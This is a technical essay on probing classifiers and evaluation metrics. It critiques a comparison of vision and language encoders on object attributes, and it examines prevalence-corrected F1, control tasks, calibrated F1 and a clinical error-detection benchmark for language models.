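| The word alone | Input embeddings, tokens averaged | 18.8 |
| The word with a space before it | Input embeddings, tokens averaged | 32.8 |
| Ten sentences | Layer 1, tokens averaged | 36.5 |
| Ten sentences | Last layer, tokens averaged | 44.9 |
| Ten sentences | Last layer, last token | 48.8 |
| Ten sentences | Layers 9–18 averaged, last token | 49.8 |

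The first two rows differ by a single space. Gemma's vocabulary has separate entries for the same letters with and without a space before them, and a word within a sentence normally begins with the first kind. Given "aardvark" alone, Gemma receives the wrong entry for "aard", and something similar happens with every other concept. Adding the space raised its score by 14 points.

In the first row, Gemma scores barely better than an untrained image network. Its score is 31 points higher in the last row, although the model's weights, the concepts, the labels and the kind of probe are the same throughout. That increase is larger than the 21-point gap between the best and worst trained encoders in the main comparison.

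DeBERTa v3 is just as sensitive to the choice of layer. It scored 31.4 from its last layer and 45.5 from an average of layers 0 to 6. The first score is below that of GloVe, a much simpler model from 2014, and the second is well above it. Choosing one over the other would have reversed a conclusion about whether modern language models represent objects better than old word vectors.

For all the image encoders, by contrast, Oneata and colleagues averaged the last layer's vectors over the positions in the picture. There is good evidence that this understates what some of them encode. *Perception Encoder* (2025) introduces an image encoder, trained on pictures and text like CLIP, whose best general-purpose vectors lie in its intermediate layers. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) reports more than 144,000 evaluations of linear probes on vision and language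 models, in which the final layer was often a poor choice. The choice of component within a layer also mattered. A fixed rule for language models captured, on average, 86% of the improvement available from choosing the best layer and component. The best fixed rule for vision models captured only 42%, so no single rule is likely to be fair to every image encoder.

Some encoders probably lose more than others. Chen and colleagues found that colour became harder to read in the final layers of several encoders, above all ViT-MAE and to a lesser extent SigLIP and DINOv2. ViT-MAE learns by filling in missing parts of pictures, and its last layers may specialise in that job. Its F1 selectivity of 35.6 is the lowest of any trained encoder except the smaller-data Max ViT, and a middle layer might have done better. (The colour experiment used a smaller version of ViT-MAE and greyscale pictures, so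 it does not show how much better.)

When an encoder is part of a larger system, a probe may need to read from a point outside the encoder. Chen and colleagues compared CLIP with the copies of it inside Molmo and mPLUG-Owl, which answer questions about pictures. Objects were much harder to identify from the copies' vectors than from the original's, but the information was easy to read again where the systems pass it to their language models. They found no such loss in PaliGemma's copy of SigLIP, which is consistent with the near-identical scores of 49.9 and 50.1 in the main comparison.

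An F1 selectivity therefore depends on both the encoder and how it is read. Gemma's 49.8 is the best of eleven attempts, while SigLIP's 50.1 comes from one standard recipe, so their near tie is weak evidence that encoders learn the same things equally well from pictures and text. The search for Gemma's recipe also used the same scores as the main comparison. Picking the best of eleven probably inflated Gemma's result only slightly, because the score is an average over 278 attributes, but it would be cleaner to choose each encoder's recipe on some of the attributes and compare the encoders on the rest.

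### Was Swin-V2 trained without labels?

Swin-V2 has the highest score of any encoder trained only on images. Oneata and colleagues describe it as self-supervised, meaning that it learned by reconstructing hidden patches of images, without object labels. Two of their conclusions depend on this description. The first is that a network can learn a great deal about objects' attributes without such labels. The second is that training on labels seems to be harmful, since Max ViT had labels and scored lower.

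The description does not match the model Oneata and colleagues used. They name the file *swinv2_large_window12_192.ms_in22k*, which Hugging Face lists as an image classifier for ImageNet-22k (also called ImageNet-21k), a collection of 14 million labelled pictures. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2021) presented both the network and a self-supervised method in *Swin Transformer V2*, which probably explains the mix-up. But they used that method for their largest models and trained the other sizes to classify images. For the "large" size, they report 90 passes over ImageNet-22k and list no self-supervised stage. The parameter count of 197 million and the ImageNet accuracy of 87.7% that Oneata and colleagues quote are also those of the large model.

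Swin-V2, the best image-only encoder, therefore almost certainly learned from labels, which removes most of the support for the argument against labels. Its lead of 3.7 points over the Max ViT trained on the same collection must come from something other than labels, perhaps the architecture or how well its last layer suits probing. One clear comparison remains among the networks trained on 1.3 million images, where ViT-MAE without labels beats Max ViT with labels by 6.6 points, though the two also differ in architecture. DINOv2 also beats the better Max ViT, by 1.2 points, but it was trained on ten times as many images.

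The other conclusion is better supported, because DINOv2 was trained without labels. It scores 44.5, which is 5.4 points above GloVe and one point below DeBERTa v3.

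## Comparing attributes and datasets

Subtracting p doesn't change the ranking of encoders probed for the same attributes, but it can change the ranking of the attributes, because each has its own p. It can also change which of two datasets looks easier.

### Equal F1 for eggs and taste

Suppose a probe for "lays eggs" and a probe for "tastes good" both have a raw F1 of 0.60. Of the 1,854 concepts, 83 lay eggs and 335 taste good.

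| | Lays eggs | Tastes good |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 0.045 | 0.181 |
| Raw F1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| F1 selectivity | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Share of the maximum (1 − p) | 58% | 51% |

To match the egg probe's selectivity, the taste probe would need a raw F1 of 0.74.

The egg probe does discriminate better. If both probes have precision and recall of 0.60, the egg probe mislabels 33 of the 1,771 concepts that don't lay eggs (1.9%), while the taste probe mislabels 134 of the 1,519 that don't taste good (8.8%). The correction therefore favours the better probe here, but the gap in selectivity is 0.14 at any shared raw F1, because it is simply the difference between the two prevalences. A perfect probe for "tastes good" would have a selectivity of 0.82, lower than that of an egg probe with a raw F1 of 0.90.

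The effect is larger when prevalences differ more, as they do in the data of Sommerauer and Fokkens (2018), in *Firearms and Tigers are Dangerous, Kitchen Knives and Zebras are Not*. They trained logistic regressions on word2vec, an older model with one vector per word, using lists of positive and negative examples that they had checked. They reported raw F1 and the class sizes, from which the last two columns follow:

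| Property | Positives | Negatives | Raw F1 | F1 selectivity | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has wheels | 79 | 349 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 95% |
| Is dangerous | 177 | 104 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 68% |
| Made of wood | 87 | 282 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 79% |
| Is yellow | 24 | 68 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 28% |

"Is dangerous" scores slightly higher than "made of wood" on raw F1 but far lower on F1 selectivity. Its F1 selectivity is also barely higher than that of yellowness, although its raw F1 is 41 points higher. This is because 63% of the words in the danger list are positive, so even a perfect probe could reach an F1 selectivity of only 0.37.

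A varying baseline can mislead with other measures too, by changing which layer appears best for a property. *Where meaning lives* compares 58 psychological properties of words using selectivity, a probe's R² minus the R² of a probe with permuted labels. The permuted probes scored between −0.58 and −0.01, so subtracting their scores raised every result by 0.01 to 0.58. In one family of models, the last fifth of the layers contained 30% of the best layers by raw R² but only 7% by selectivity.

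### Easy and hard attributes

Oneata and colleagues give F1 selectivity, out of 100, for four attributes and four encoders:

| Attribute | Swin-V2 | Gemma | CLIP (image) | CLIP (text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has 4 legs | 78.5 | 75.7 | 76.6 | 71.6 |
| Tastes sweet | 72.9 | 71.8 | 72.9 | 59.8 |
| Made of wood | 46.1 | 49.7 | 47.8 | 43.8 |
| Is dangerous | 38.7 | 51.0 | 44.8 | 38.9 |

Prevalence cannot explain the gap between the top and bottom rows. With 299 dangerous concepts, the maximum selectivity for "is dangerous" is about 84, and Swin-V2 reaches 46% of it. The maximum for "has 4 legs" is at most 100, so Swin-V2 reaches at least 78% of it.

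Scores within a row are directly comparable. Gemma's advantage on danger fits the idea that people write about danger more than they show it in photographs. But CLIP's text encoder also works from words, and it does no better than Swin-V2. It was trained on captions, which probably describe what is in the picture and seldom mention the harm it could cause.

Individual mistakes give a better idea of what the probes have learned. The probes on Swin-V2 and CLIP's image encoder both predicted that a tablecloth has four legs, presumably because photographs show tablecloths on tables. All four probes predicted that a kangaroo has four legs, and all four failed to predict that skis are made of wood.

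Across all 278 attributes, the easiest for every encoder was "is mammal" and the hardest was "different sizes". Oneata and colleagues point out that "different sizes" describes how a concept's instances vary, rather than a property of any one instance. Averaging the photographs into one vector may well remove that variation. The attribute's prevalence may also explain the result. Most kinds of object come in different sizes, and if GPT-4o assigned the attribute to 80% of the concepts, the maximum F1 selectivity would be 20. One would need to know the actual prevalence before calling the attribute hard.

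The attributes in the McRae data also fall into ten types. Taxonomic attributes ("is mammal"), visual motion and taste were the easiest to predict. Image encoders, especially those trained with text, generally beat the older word vectors and to some extent the language models. This held even for encyclopedic attributes and functions, which ought to be easier to learn from text. These comparisons between encoders are sound, but comparing types with each other is riskier. The taste type, for example, has only two attributes, "tastes good" and "tastes sweet", so its average is weak evidence about taste in general.

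Attributes that were hard for one encoder were mostly hard for the others. Oneata and colleagues found that encoders' scores were highly correlated across attributes, especially between two image encoders or two language models, and interpreted this as a sign that good encoders converge. Some of the correlation must come from the attributes themselves. A badly labelled attribute is hard for every encoder, and a common attribute has a low maximum score for every encoder, even if the encoders' representations have nothing in common.

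### Binder's ratings, split in half

The second dataset comes from the neurologist Jeffrey Binder and colleagues, who asked people how strongly they associated a word with each of 65 aspects of experience, such as brightness, pain or movement of the arms. Oneata and colleagues used the 155 concepts that are also in THINGS. In their main analysis, they predicted the average rating with a linear regression and measured the typical size of the error. On that measure, "angry" was the easiest attribute and "sound" the hardest for most encoders.

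This measure also has a base-rate problem. Always predicting the mean rating gives a typical error equal to the standard deviation of the ratings. Few objects have anything to do with anger, so the anger ratings probably vary little, and even this guess would have a small error.

The F1 scores come from the median-split version of these ratings. The last two columns below are calculated from the published averages. They show F1 selectivity divided by its average maximum, which is 88.6 on McRae×THINGS and about 49.4 on Binder.

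| Encoder | Raw F1, McRae | Raw F1, Binder | Selectivity, McRae | Selectivity, Binder | Share of maximum, McRae | Share of maximum, Binder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 61.2 | 76.3 | 49.8 | 25.7 | 56% | 52% |
| SigLIP | 61.5 | 75.8 | 50.1 | 25.2 | 57% | 51% |
| GloVe | 50.5 | 73.9 | 39.1 | 23.3 | 44% | 47% |
| Max ViT (1.3 million images) | 40.4 | 61.0 | 29.0 | 10.4 | 33% | 21% |
| Untrained SigLIP | 26.8 | 59.8 | 15.4 | 9.3 | 17% | 19% |

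Gemma's raw F1 is much higher on Binder's attributes than on McRae's, but its F1 selectivity is only about half as high. Neither comparison is a believable measure of how well Gemma represents the two sets of attributes, because guessing alone would earn about 50 points of raw F1 on Binder, and subtracting those points also halves the maximum possible selectivity. As a fraction of the maximum for each dataset, Gemma's selectivity is about the same on both, GloVe's is slightly higher on Binder, and Max ViT's is clearly lower on Binder.

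The shares are approximate because they are calculated by dividing the average selectivity by the average maximum, not by averaging each attribute's share. If a probe reaches 80% of the maximum on an attribute with a prevalence of 0.05 and 20% on one with a prevalence of 0.5, the average share is 50%, but the ratio of the averages is 59%, because the rare attribute has a higher maximum and so gets more weight. This matters little on Binder, where every prevalence is close to one half. On McRae×THINGS it could shift the figures by several points in either direction.

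On Binder, untrained SigLIP and Max ViT both have positive selectivity but a lower raw F1 than a classifier that labels every item positive, which would get about 67. The untrained network's positive labels are still right more often than chance, since its probes have an average precision of 60.6% and only about half the items are positive. Its probes score below 67 because they label only about half the items positive.

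The datasets also differ in ways that no adjustment to F1 can remove. Each Binder probe was trained on about 124 concepts, compared with 1,483 for McRae×THINGS. People supplied the Binder ratings, while GPT-4o supplied the other labels. A median split also labels half the objects "angry" even if the raters thought none were, so the probe has to reproduce differences that may be mostly noise. The table is therefore not enough to conclude that any encoder encodes more about what objects are than about how people experience them.

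### Taste or food?

Everything that tastes good in the THINGS data is a food. Suppose that 500 of the 1,854 concepts are foods. A probe that detected food perfectly but had no information about taste would find all 335 tasty things and wrongly label the other 165 foods as tasty. Its precision would be 0.67, its raw F1 0.80 and its F1 selectivity 0.62, which is higher than any encoder's average. Subtracting p does not remove what the probe gains from detecting food.

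To see how common this is, Oneata and colleagues took each attribute and found the largest share of its positives that fell within one of THINGS's supercategories, such as food or animals. They then correlated this share with F1 selectivity across the attributes, separately for each encoder:

| Encoder | Correlation |
|---|---|
| CLIP (image) | 0.594 |
| FastText | 0.578 |
| SigLIP | 0.561 |
| Swin-V2 | 0.545 |
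| Gemma | 0.543 |
| ViT-MAE | 0.495 |
| Untrained SigLIP | 0.339 |

Squaring the correlation shows that the overlap is associated with about 35% of the variation between attributes for CLIP's image encoder and 11% for the untrained network. The three easiest types of attribute fit the pattern. Taxonomic attributes are categories, both taste attributes apply only to foods, and many of the motion attributes, such as "eats grass", apply only to animals.

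The correlation can't show that the probes detect categories instead of attributes. Encoders may represent attributes confined to one supercategory better, and such attributes may also be rarer on average, which would give them a higher ceiling. The overlap is also an incomplete measure of how well a supercategory predicts an attribute. Oneata and colleagues describe it as the extent to which predicting the supercategory would give high precision, but the share of positives inside a supercategory is the recall of that prediction. For example, if everything that eats grass is an animal but most animals don't eat grass, labelling all animals positive would have perfect recall and poor precision. The F1 of that prediction would be more informative.

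The correlation also has no obvious relation to an encoder's quality. FastText has the second-highest correlation of the 17 encoders but ranks thirteenth on F1 selectivity. So category overlap is a bigger problem for claims about which attributes networks represent well than for claims about which network is best.

Sommerauer and Fokkens ran into the same problem in 2018. They expected "made of wood" to be nearly impossible to learn from text, but the probe scored 0.84. They attributed this to the negative examples, many of which were animals and foods, so the probe could do well just by telling furniture from food. This suspect result has the second-highest F1 selectivity in the first table of their scores above, far ahead of "is dangerous".

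They addressed this by adding negatives that resemble the positives. For "has wheels", they looked for words close to "car", "sledge" and "ship" and asked crowdworkers which have wheels. On a list for "dangerous" built only from such judgements, the logistic regression still reached an F1 of 0.86. It classified a rhinoceros as dangerous and giraffes and zebras as harmless, and it recognised cocaine as dangerous although most of the dangerous words were weapons or animals. They concluded that word vectors capture danger, an attribute that cuts across categories. The evidence is suggestive, but 61% of the list is positive, so labelling every word dangerous would have scored 0.76. Beating their comparison method also proves little, because that method, which labelled the words nearest to the average dangerous word as positive, scored only 0.61.

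Sommerauer (2022) was more doubtful in a later thesis, *Diagnosing Semantic Properties in Distributional Representations of Word Meaning*. The test words were all new, so Sommerauer replaced Hewitt and Liang's control with one based on similarity. The control's positives form a chain that starts with a random word, adds its nearest neighbour, then that word's nearest neighbour, and so on until the chain is as long as the real list of positives. These words resemble each other but need not share the property, so a probe can do well on the control through general similarity. This makes the control much harder to beat than one without similarity. On vectors trained on Wikipedia, the control probes had an average weighted F1 of about 0.76, compared with 0.57 for probes on random vectors.

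On the Wikipedia vectors, 11 of 21 properties scored higher than this stricter control. "Lays eggs" did so there and on both sets of vectors trained on news. "Is dangerous" and "made of wood" did so only on Wikipedia, and "sweet" only on the news vectors. The control may be too strict, because on average 70% of its positives came from a single class of the real task, so it often contained part of the property itself.

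Sommerauer also looked at difficult test words, those whose nearest neighbour in the training set had the opposite label. For "is dangerous" on Wikipedia, the probe got 7 of these 14 words right, compared with 27 of the 28 whose neighbour had the same label. In a comparison task of matching size and balance, where the probe picked out words for women such as "nun" and "actress", it got 9 of 11 difficult words right, so a lack of data doesn't explain the poor result for "is dangerous". Sommerauer concludes that the probes seem to learn fine-grained categories and not isolated properties. The word vectors are old and the lists are small, so the result may not hold for Gemma or SigLIP, but F1 selectivity would not reveal it if it did.

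### Shuffling within supercategories

A better control for McRae×THINGS would keep the link between attributes and supercategories and break everything else. It could work like this:

1. Assign every concept to one supercategory, with a separate group for those that fit none.
2. For each attribute, shuffle the real labels among the concepts of the same supercategory, separately in the training and test data.
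3. Train a new probe on the shuffled labels and score it on the shuffled test labels.
4. Repeat with new shuffles, average the scores and subtract the average from the real probe's score.

The control would shuffle the foods' labels only among foods, so 335 foods would still be labelled tasty and no hammer would be. The procedure copies the position control of Mehrafarin and Konstas, who shuffled independently within each cross-validation fold and reused the real probe's penalty on large weights.

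One can also calculate a floor without training anything. Suppose group k has n_k concepts, of which a share p_k have the attribute, and a guesser labels that same share of each group positive at random. It expects n_k p_k² true positives in each group, and it labels as many concepts positive as there are real positives. So

expected F1 = (sum of n_k p_k²) / (sum of n_k p_k)

With only one group this is just p. The table uses the 500 invented foods, and supposes that the 83 egg-layers are among 300 animals:

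| Guesser | Tastes good | Lays eggs |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses at the overall prevalence | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Guesses at each group's own rate | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Labels the whole group positive | 0.80 | 0.43 |

A probe for "tastes good" with a raw F1 of 0.85 would have an F1 selectivity of 0.67, but it would score only 0.18 above the second guesser and 0.05 above the third.

With F1, the trained version can score very differently on two attributes even if it recognises only the group in both cases. Such a control probe would give every food a probability of 0.67 of tasting good. That is above the default threshold, so it would label all foods positive and score 0.80. It would give every animal a probability of 0.28 of laying eggs, label none of them positive and score 0. Mehrafarin and Konstas avoided this problem by using AUROC, which needs no threshold. With F1, it would be safer to calculate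 the scores of both group guessers and require the probe to beat the better one.

*Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting whether a test was in a language model's training data, similarly requires both a control with randomised labels and the strongest possible classifier based on surface differences between the two sets of items. For THINGS, the equivalent classifier would be one given only the supercategory.

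Supercategories are coarse, however. A probe that tells mammals from birds, fish and insects would beat the control for "lays eggs" even if it detected nothing about eggs. One could shuffle within smaller groups, but shuffling changes nothing in a group where every member has the attribute or none does. With small enough groups, the control becomes identical to the real task and selectivity falls to zero. It isn't clear what a probe for egg-laying could find beyond these categories, since knowing which animals are birds, fish and insects is enough to identify nearly all the egg-layers. A low score against such a control would mean that the attribute adds little to the categories, not that the encoder lacks the information.

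Another approach reverses the usual probe and predicts the vectors from the properties. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, argue that ordinary probe scores for different properties have no common scale. Their probes on a speech model identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but they say these scores don't establish which property matters more to the representation. They therefore predict the vectors from all the properties together, then drop one property and measure how much more of the variance goes unexplained. On THINGS, one could predict an encoder's vectors from supercategories and taste, then leave out taste. If the error hardly rises, taste explains little beyond what the food supercategory already explains.

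That handles correlated attributes, but the result again depends on the prevalence p. If the average vectors of positives and negatives are a distance d apart, the attribute accounts for p(1 − p)d² of the variance. For the same d, "tastes good" would account for about 3.5 times as much as "lays eggs" because it is more common.

### Encoding and use

Even a probe that passed all these controls would show only that the vectors contain the information. To find out whether a network uses it, researchers have to change the vectors and observe the effect. In a standard test described by Wang and colleagues, Elazar and colleagues found a property's direction with a linear probe, removed that direction from the representation and measured how much the model's performance changed.

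An attribute can be decodable without being causally used. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small networks to close nested brackets in the right order. Probes could read the nesting depth, with a correlation of 0.67 between predicted and true depth on the harder tasks, but removing the depth direction did not lower accuracy. When the researchers stopped the network from attending to the matching opening bracket, accuracy on distant pairs fell by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points when they blocked a random connection. They do not conclude that depth is irrelevant, because other interventions suggested that the attention mechanism uses it to select which positions to attend to. Removing a direction at one point in the network tests only whether later computations use it.

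Larger models show weaker versions of the same gap. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether directions for category membership could be read and whether changing them changed the model's word predictions. In Qwen3 14B, the directions were often fairly readable, but changing them had little effect. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke a probe for true and false statements into simpler features. Features chosen partly for their level of activity changed the model's behaviour 17.6% of the time, nearly three times as often as the features best aligned with the probe.

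Oneata and colleagues did not test whether the models use the information that the probes found. It is hard to say what use would mean for an image encoder on its own, such as DINOv2, because its task never requires classifying anything as dangerous. One could test this on PaliGemma by asking whether the object in a photograph is dangerous, removing the "is dangerous" direction from its image vectors, and asking again. Removing a random direction of the same size would show how much damage any change does. If the answers changed only when the "is dangerous" direction was removed, PaliGemma would be using something that the probe had found, though removing a direction for "is a weapon" might have the same effect.

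## Other ways to correct for a tendency to say yes

F1 selectivity is one of several ways to stop a probe from scoring well just by labelling many items positive. The alternatives differ in the guesser they assume, whether they subtract or divide, and how much weight they give to true negatives. One set of counts is enough to compare most of them.

### Six scores for one probe

Suppose a probe for "is dangerous" labels 300 of the 1,854 THINGS concepts positive, including 200 of the 299 dangerous ones. It then has 100 false positives, 99 false negatives and 1,455 true negatives. The third column shows the scores of a classifier that labels every concept dangerous.

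| Measure | Probe | Always positive | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw F1 | 0.67 | 0.28 | How well do the positive labels match the real positives? |
| F1 selectivity | 0.51 | 0.12 | How far is F1 above guessing at the attribute's own frequency? |
| F1 above the always-positive classifier | 0.39 | 0 | How far is F1 above the best blind strategy? |
| Chance-normalised F1 | 0.60 | 0.14 | How much of the distance from guessing to perfection has the probe covered? |
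| Balanced accuracy | 0.80 | 0.50 | What share of each class does the probe get right, on average? |
| Matthews correlation | 0.60 | 0 | How closely do the probe's labels correlate with the real ones? |

Chance-normalised F1 is (F1 − p)/(1 − p), which is F1 selectivity divided by the highest value it can reach. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall on the positives (0.67 here) and recall on the negatives (0.94). Any classifier that ignores its input gets 0.5 on average, however often it labels items positive. The Matthews correlation is the ordinary correlation coefficient between two columns of zeros and ones:

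(TP/N − pq) / √(p(1 − p) q(1 − q))

It is 0 on average for random labels at any rate. (For a classifier that gives every item the same label the formula divides by zero, and the convention is to report 0.)

Two of the scores are 0.60 because this probe's positive rate q almost exactly equals the prevalence p. When q equals p, precision, recall and F1 are equal. TP/N is then p × F1, so the Matthews correlation simplifies to (F1 − p)/(1 − p), which is the formula for chance-normalised F1. Balanced accuracy also equals this value when rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect probe scores 1.

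The measures can rank probes differently when a probe labels too many or too few items positive. In the earlier example of two probes for an attribute that half the items have, probe A found every positive but mislabelled 80% of the negatives, while probe B found 70% of the positives and mislabelled 30% of the negatives. Probe A scores slightly higher on chance-normalised F1, at 0.43 against 0.40. Probe B scores higher on the Matthews correlation, at 0.40 against 0.33, and on balanced accuracy, at 0.70 against 0.60. So dividing by 1 − p adds no correction for a tendency to label items positive beyond the one made by subtracting p.

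Balanced accuracy hides false alarms when positives are rare. A probe that finds 80% of the egg-layers and mislabels 10% of everything else has a balanced accuracy of 0.85, even though nearly three quarters of its positive labels are wrong.

### Dividing by the room that is left

Sharma and colleagues proposed chance-normalised F1 for comparing classifiers of cognitive distortions, which are habits of biased thinking such as assuming you know what other people think. They started with 2,530 texts that people had written to therapists and that human annotators had labelled, then had GPT-4 and GPT-4o label the same texts. They trained the same language model separately on each set of labels. Label frequencies differed between the sets, so the raw scores were not comparable.

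Their formula comes from Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between two raters:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

They used weighted F1 as the observed agreement. For chance agreement, they used the expected weighted F1 of a guesser that picks each class at the rate it occurs. This equals the sum of the squared class shares, which is p² + (1 − p)² for two classes with shares p and 1 − p.

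The correction changed some of the paper's comparisons. On the task of detecting whether a text contains any distortion, a model trained and tested on human labels had a weighted F1 of 0.813, slightly above the 0.809 for one trained and tested on a set of GPT-4o's labels. After normalisation, the human-label model scored 0.475 and the GPT-4o-label model 0.551. The guesser's score, calculated from these figures, was about 0.64 for the human labels and 0.57 for GPT-4o's. With another set of GPT-4o labels, the GPT-4o-label model led by 0.800 to 0.778 before normalisation but trailed by 0.469 to 0.503 afterwards, an exception to the paper's statement that models trained on AI labels consistently did better. A higher score shows that a model could predict the labels more easily, but not that the labels were right. Three psychology experts who reviewed 101 disputed texts did not clearly prefer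 either source.

Cohen's original kappa computes chance agreement from both raters' frequencies, which for a probe are p and q. Sharma and colleagues assume that q equals p, as in F1 selectivity. They also use weighted F1, which gives credit for the majority class. In the "is dangerous" example, a classifier that labels nothing dangerous would score 0.13 on their version and −0.19 on the version that uses positive-class F1.

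The positive-class version gives every attribute a maximum of 1. It is the "share of the maximum" that made the McRae and Binder results roughly comparable. Its scores still depend on prevalence, however. A probe that finds 80% of positives and mislabels 10% of negatives gets 0.38 at a prevalence of 4.5%, 0.65 at 18.1% and 0.68 at 50%. At 95% it gets −1.27, because its F1 is 0.06 below the guesser's and the formula divides that difference by 0.05. Dividing by 0.05 also multiplies the sampling error by 20. Chance-normalised F1 is therefore best used for attributes that are not too common.

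### Dividing by the control score

A similar-looking formula behaves quite differently. In *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations*, Kokot and Poelman (2025) probed Glot500-m, a language model covering 511 languages, for whether a question asks for a yes or no or for some other content. They trained controls on shuffled labels and defined selectivity as

(accuracy − control accuracy) / control accuracy

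This measures the gain as a multiple of the floor. The last column below, calculated from their figures, divides the same gain by the difference between the control and 100%.

| Language | Real probe | Control | Difference | Divided by control | Divided by remaining room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 97.3 | 50.0 | 47.3 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Japanese | 82.6 | 39.8 | 42.8 | 1.07 | 0.71 |
| Arabic | 85.7 | 71.4 | 14.3 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

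Japanese has the highest selectivity of all seven languages, although its probe made more than six times as many errors as the English one. It ranks first only because its control scored ten points below chance. Always giving the same answer would have been right on half of the Japanese test questions, and if 50% were the minimum control score, Japanese selectivity would be 0.65. When a control happens to score low, selectivity rises for two reasons, because the probe's gain over the control is larger and that gain is divided by a smaller number.

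The formula also gives each language its own maximum. With a control of 71.4%, a perfect Arabic probe could reach only 0.40, while a perfect English probe could reach 1. For F1 the differences would be very large. If probes for "lays eggs" and "tastes good" both had a raw F1 of 0.60, dividing their F1 selectivity by p would give 12.4 and 2.3, so an average over attributes would mostly reflect the rarest ones.

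Kokot and Poelman also probed for numerical properties, such as the depth of a sentence's grammatical tree, and divided the reduction in squared error by the control's error. This works well because a perfect probe has an error of 0, so it always scores 1. The equivalent for accuracy is to divide the gain in accuracy by the control's error rate, as in the last column.

### Recomputing F1 at one prevalence

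Instead of correcting the score afterwards, one can calculate what F1 would have been if every attribute were equally common. Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, proposed this for cases such as monitoring a deployed classifier, where a change in F1 from one period to the next may reflect only a change in how many positives there were. If π₀ is the chosen prevalence, then

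calibrated F1 = 2TP / (2TP + c × FP + FN), where c = (1 − π₀)p / (π₀(1 − p))

The factor c rescales the false positives to the number expected if positives made up a share π₀ of the items and recall and the false-positive rate stayed the same. If π₀ equals p, then c is 1 and the result is ordinary F1.

Calibration removes the effect of an attribute's prevalence, but the choice of π₀ can determine which probe scores higher. The table compares the "is dangerous" probe with the invented egg probe, which correctly identified 50 of 83 egg-layers and had 50 false positives.

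| Prevalence used | Is dangerous | Lays eggs |
|---|---|---|
| Each attribute's own | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| 50% | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| 4.5% | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| 0.1% | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The danger probe has higher recall and the egg probe has a lower false-positive rate, and false positives matter more when π₀ is low. Calibrated F1 still rewards labelling everything positive, but the reward is now the same for every attribute. At a π₀ of 50%, the always-positive classifier scores 0.67 on all of them.

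Jørgensen and Hansen, who matched a language model's internal features to topic tags, set π₀ to 0.001 after finding that 0.5 worked badly. They explain that people who post on Stack Exchange often leave out tags for secondary topics. A post tagged "PhD" may mention Europe without having the tag "Europe", so if a feature responds to the mention of Europe, the response is wrongly counted as a false positive. A low π₀ favours strict thresholds, which pick out posts where the topic comes up often. This choice is sensible for their labels, but it depends on those labels and on their aim of finding features that steer the model's writing.

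With few positives, calibrated F1 becomes unstable in a way that depends on π₀. In the paper's simulation of 10,000 items, π₀ was 0.5. If 10 of those items are positive, the weight c on each false positive is about 0.001, so 100 false positives count as only a tenth of one. The score then depends almost entirely on how many of the 10 positives the probe finds, and can take only about 11 distinct values. A low π₀ can instead make each false positive count too much. On a test set with 17 egg-layers among 371 concepts and π₀ at 0.001, each false positive counts as 48. A probe that finds 10 egg-layers would score 0.74 with no false positives and 0.27 with one.

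### Fifteen language models and one altered sentence

A tendency to label items positive has also misled evaluations outside probing. In *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, Zhang and Beheshti (2026) asked 15 language models whether medical notes contained an error. The four test sets, in English, Chinese and Japanese, are mostly made up of paired notes. One note in each pair has an error, such as naming the wrong bacterium as the cause of an infection, and the other is the same note with that sentence correct. The models saw each note separately, and the researchers counted a pair as correct only if a model flagged the note with the error and cleared the other.

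Flipping a coin for each note would get 25% of pairs right, and 13 of the 15 models averaged less than that. Yet in 32 of the 60 combinations of model and test set, F1 was at least 0.6 while the score on pairs was under 25%. The more notes a model flagged, the higher its F1 tended to be (correlation 0.85) and the lower its score on pairs (−0.49). The highest F1 in all 240 runs was 0.80, on the Japanese set, where 190 of the 295 notes contain an error and flagging every note would score 0.78.

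Gemma 3-4B, a small Google model, is the plainest example of the problem. With a neutral prompt, it flagged all 208 notes in one English test set, though half of them were correct. Its F1 was 0.67, its balanced accuracy 0.50 and its Matthews correlation 0. Its F1 selectivity would be 0.17, because subtracting p does not remove all of the credit that F1 gives for flagging everything.

On another English set, 52% of the 597 notes contain an error. These are the results for two models with the same neutral prompt. The F1-based corrections are calculated from the published figures:

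| Measure | Gemma 3-4B | UltraMedical 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of notes flagged | 98.7% | 50.4% |
| Raw F1 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| F1 selectivity | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Chance-normalised F1 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Rate-matched selectivity | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.09 | 0.28 |

Raw F1 ranks the wrong model first. F1 selectivity and chance-normalised F1 do too, because p is the same for both models. Rate-matched selectivity and the two measures that use true negatives rank the models correctly.

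A score below 25%, the expected score for coin-flipping, can reflect a preference for one answer as well as a lack of knowledge. For example, a guesser that flags 90% of notes at random gets only 9% of pairs right. Models also tend to give the same answer to two notes that differ by one sentence. If a model labels 20% of pairs correctly, gives both notes the same label in the other 80%, and never reverses the labels, it clearly detects something, even though it scores below a coin-flipper.

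A fairer test of whether a model can detect errors is the share of pairs it gets right minus the share it gets the wrong way round. On complete pairs, this equals recall minus the false-positive rate. The published averages give about 1 percentage point for Gemma 3-4B, 15 for Llama 3.1-70B and 21 for Qwen 3-32B, so several of the models that scored below 25% on pairs had some ability to detect errors. The main finding still holds, because F1 ranked the weakest models highest. On the 597-note set, the three models with the highest average F1 had the three lowest scores on pairs, between 4.5% and 5.9%.

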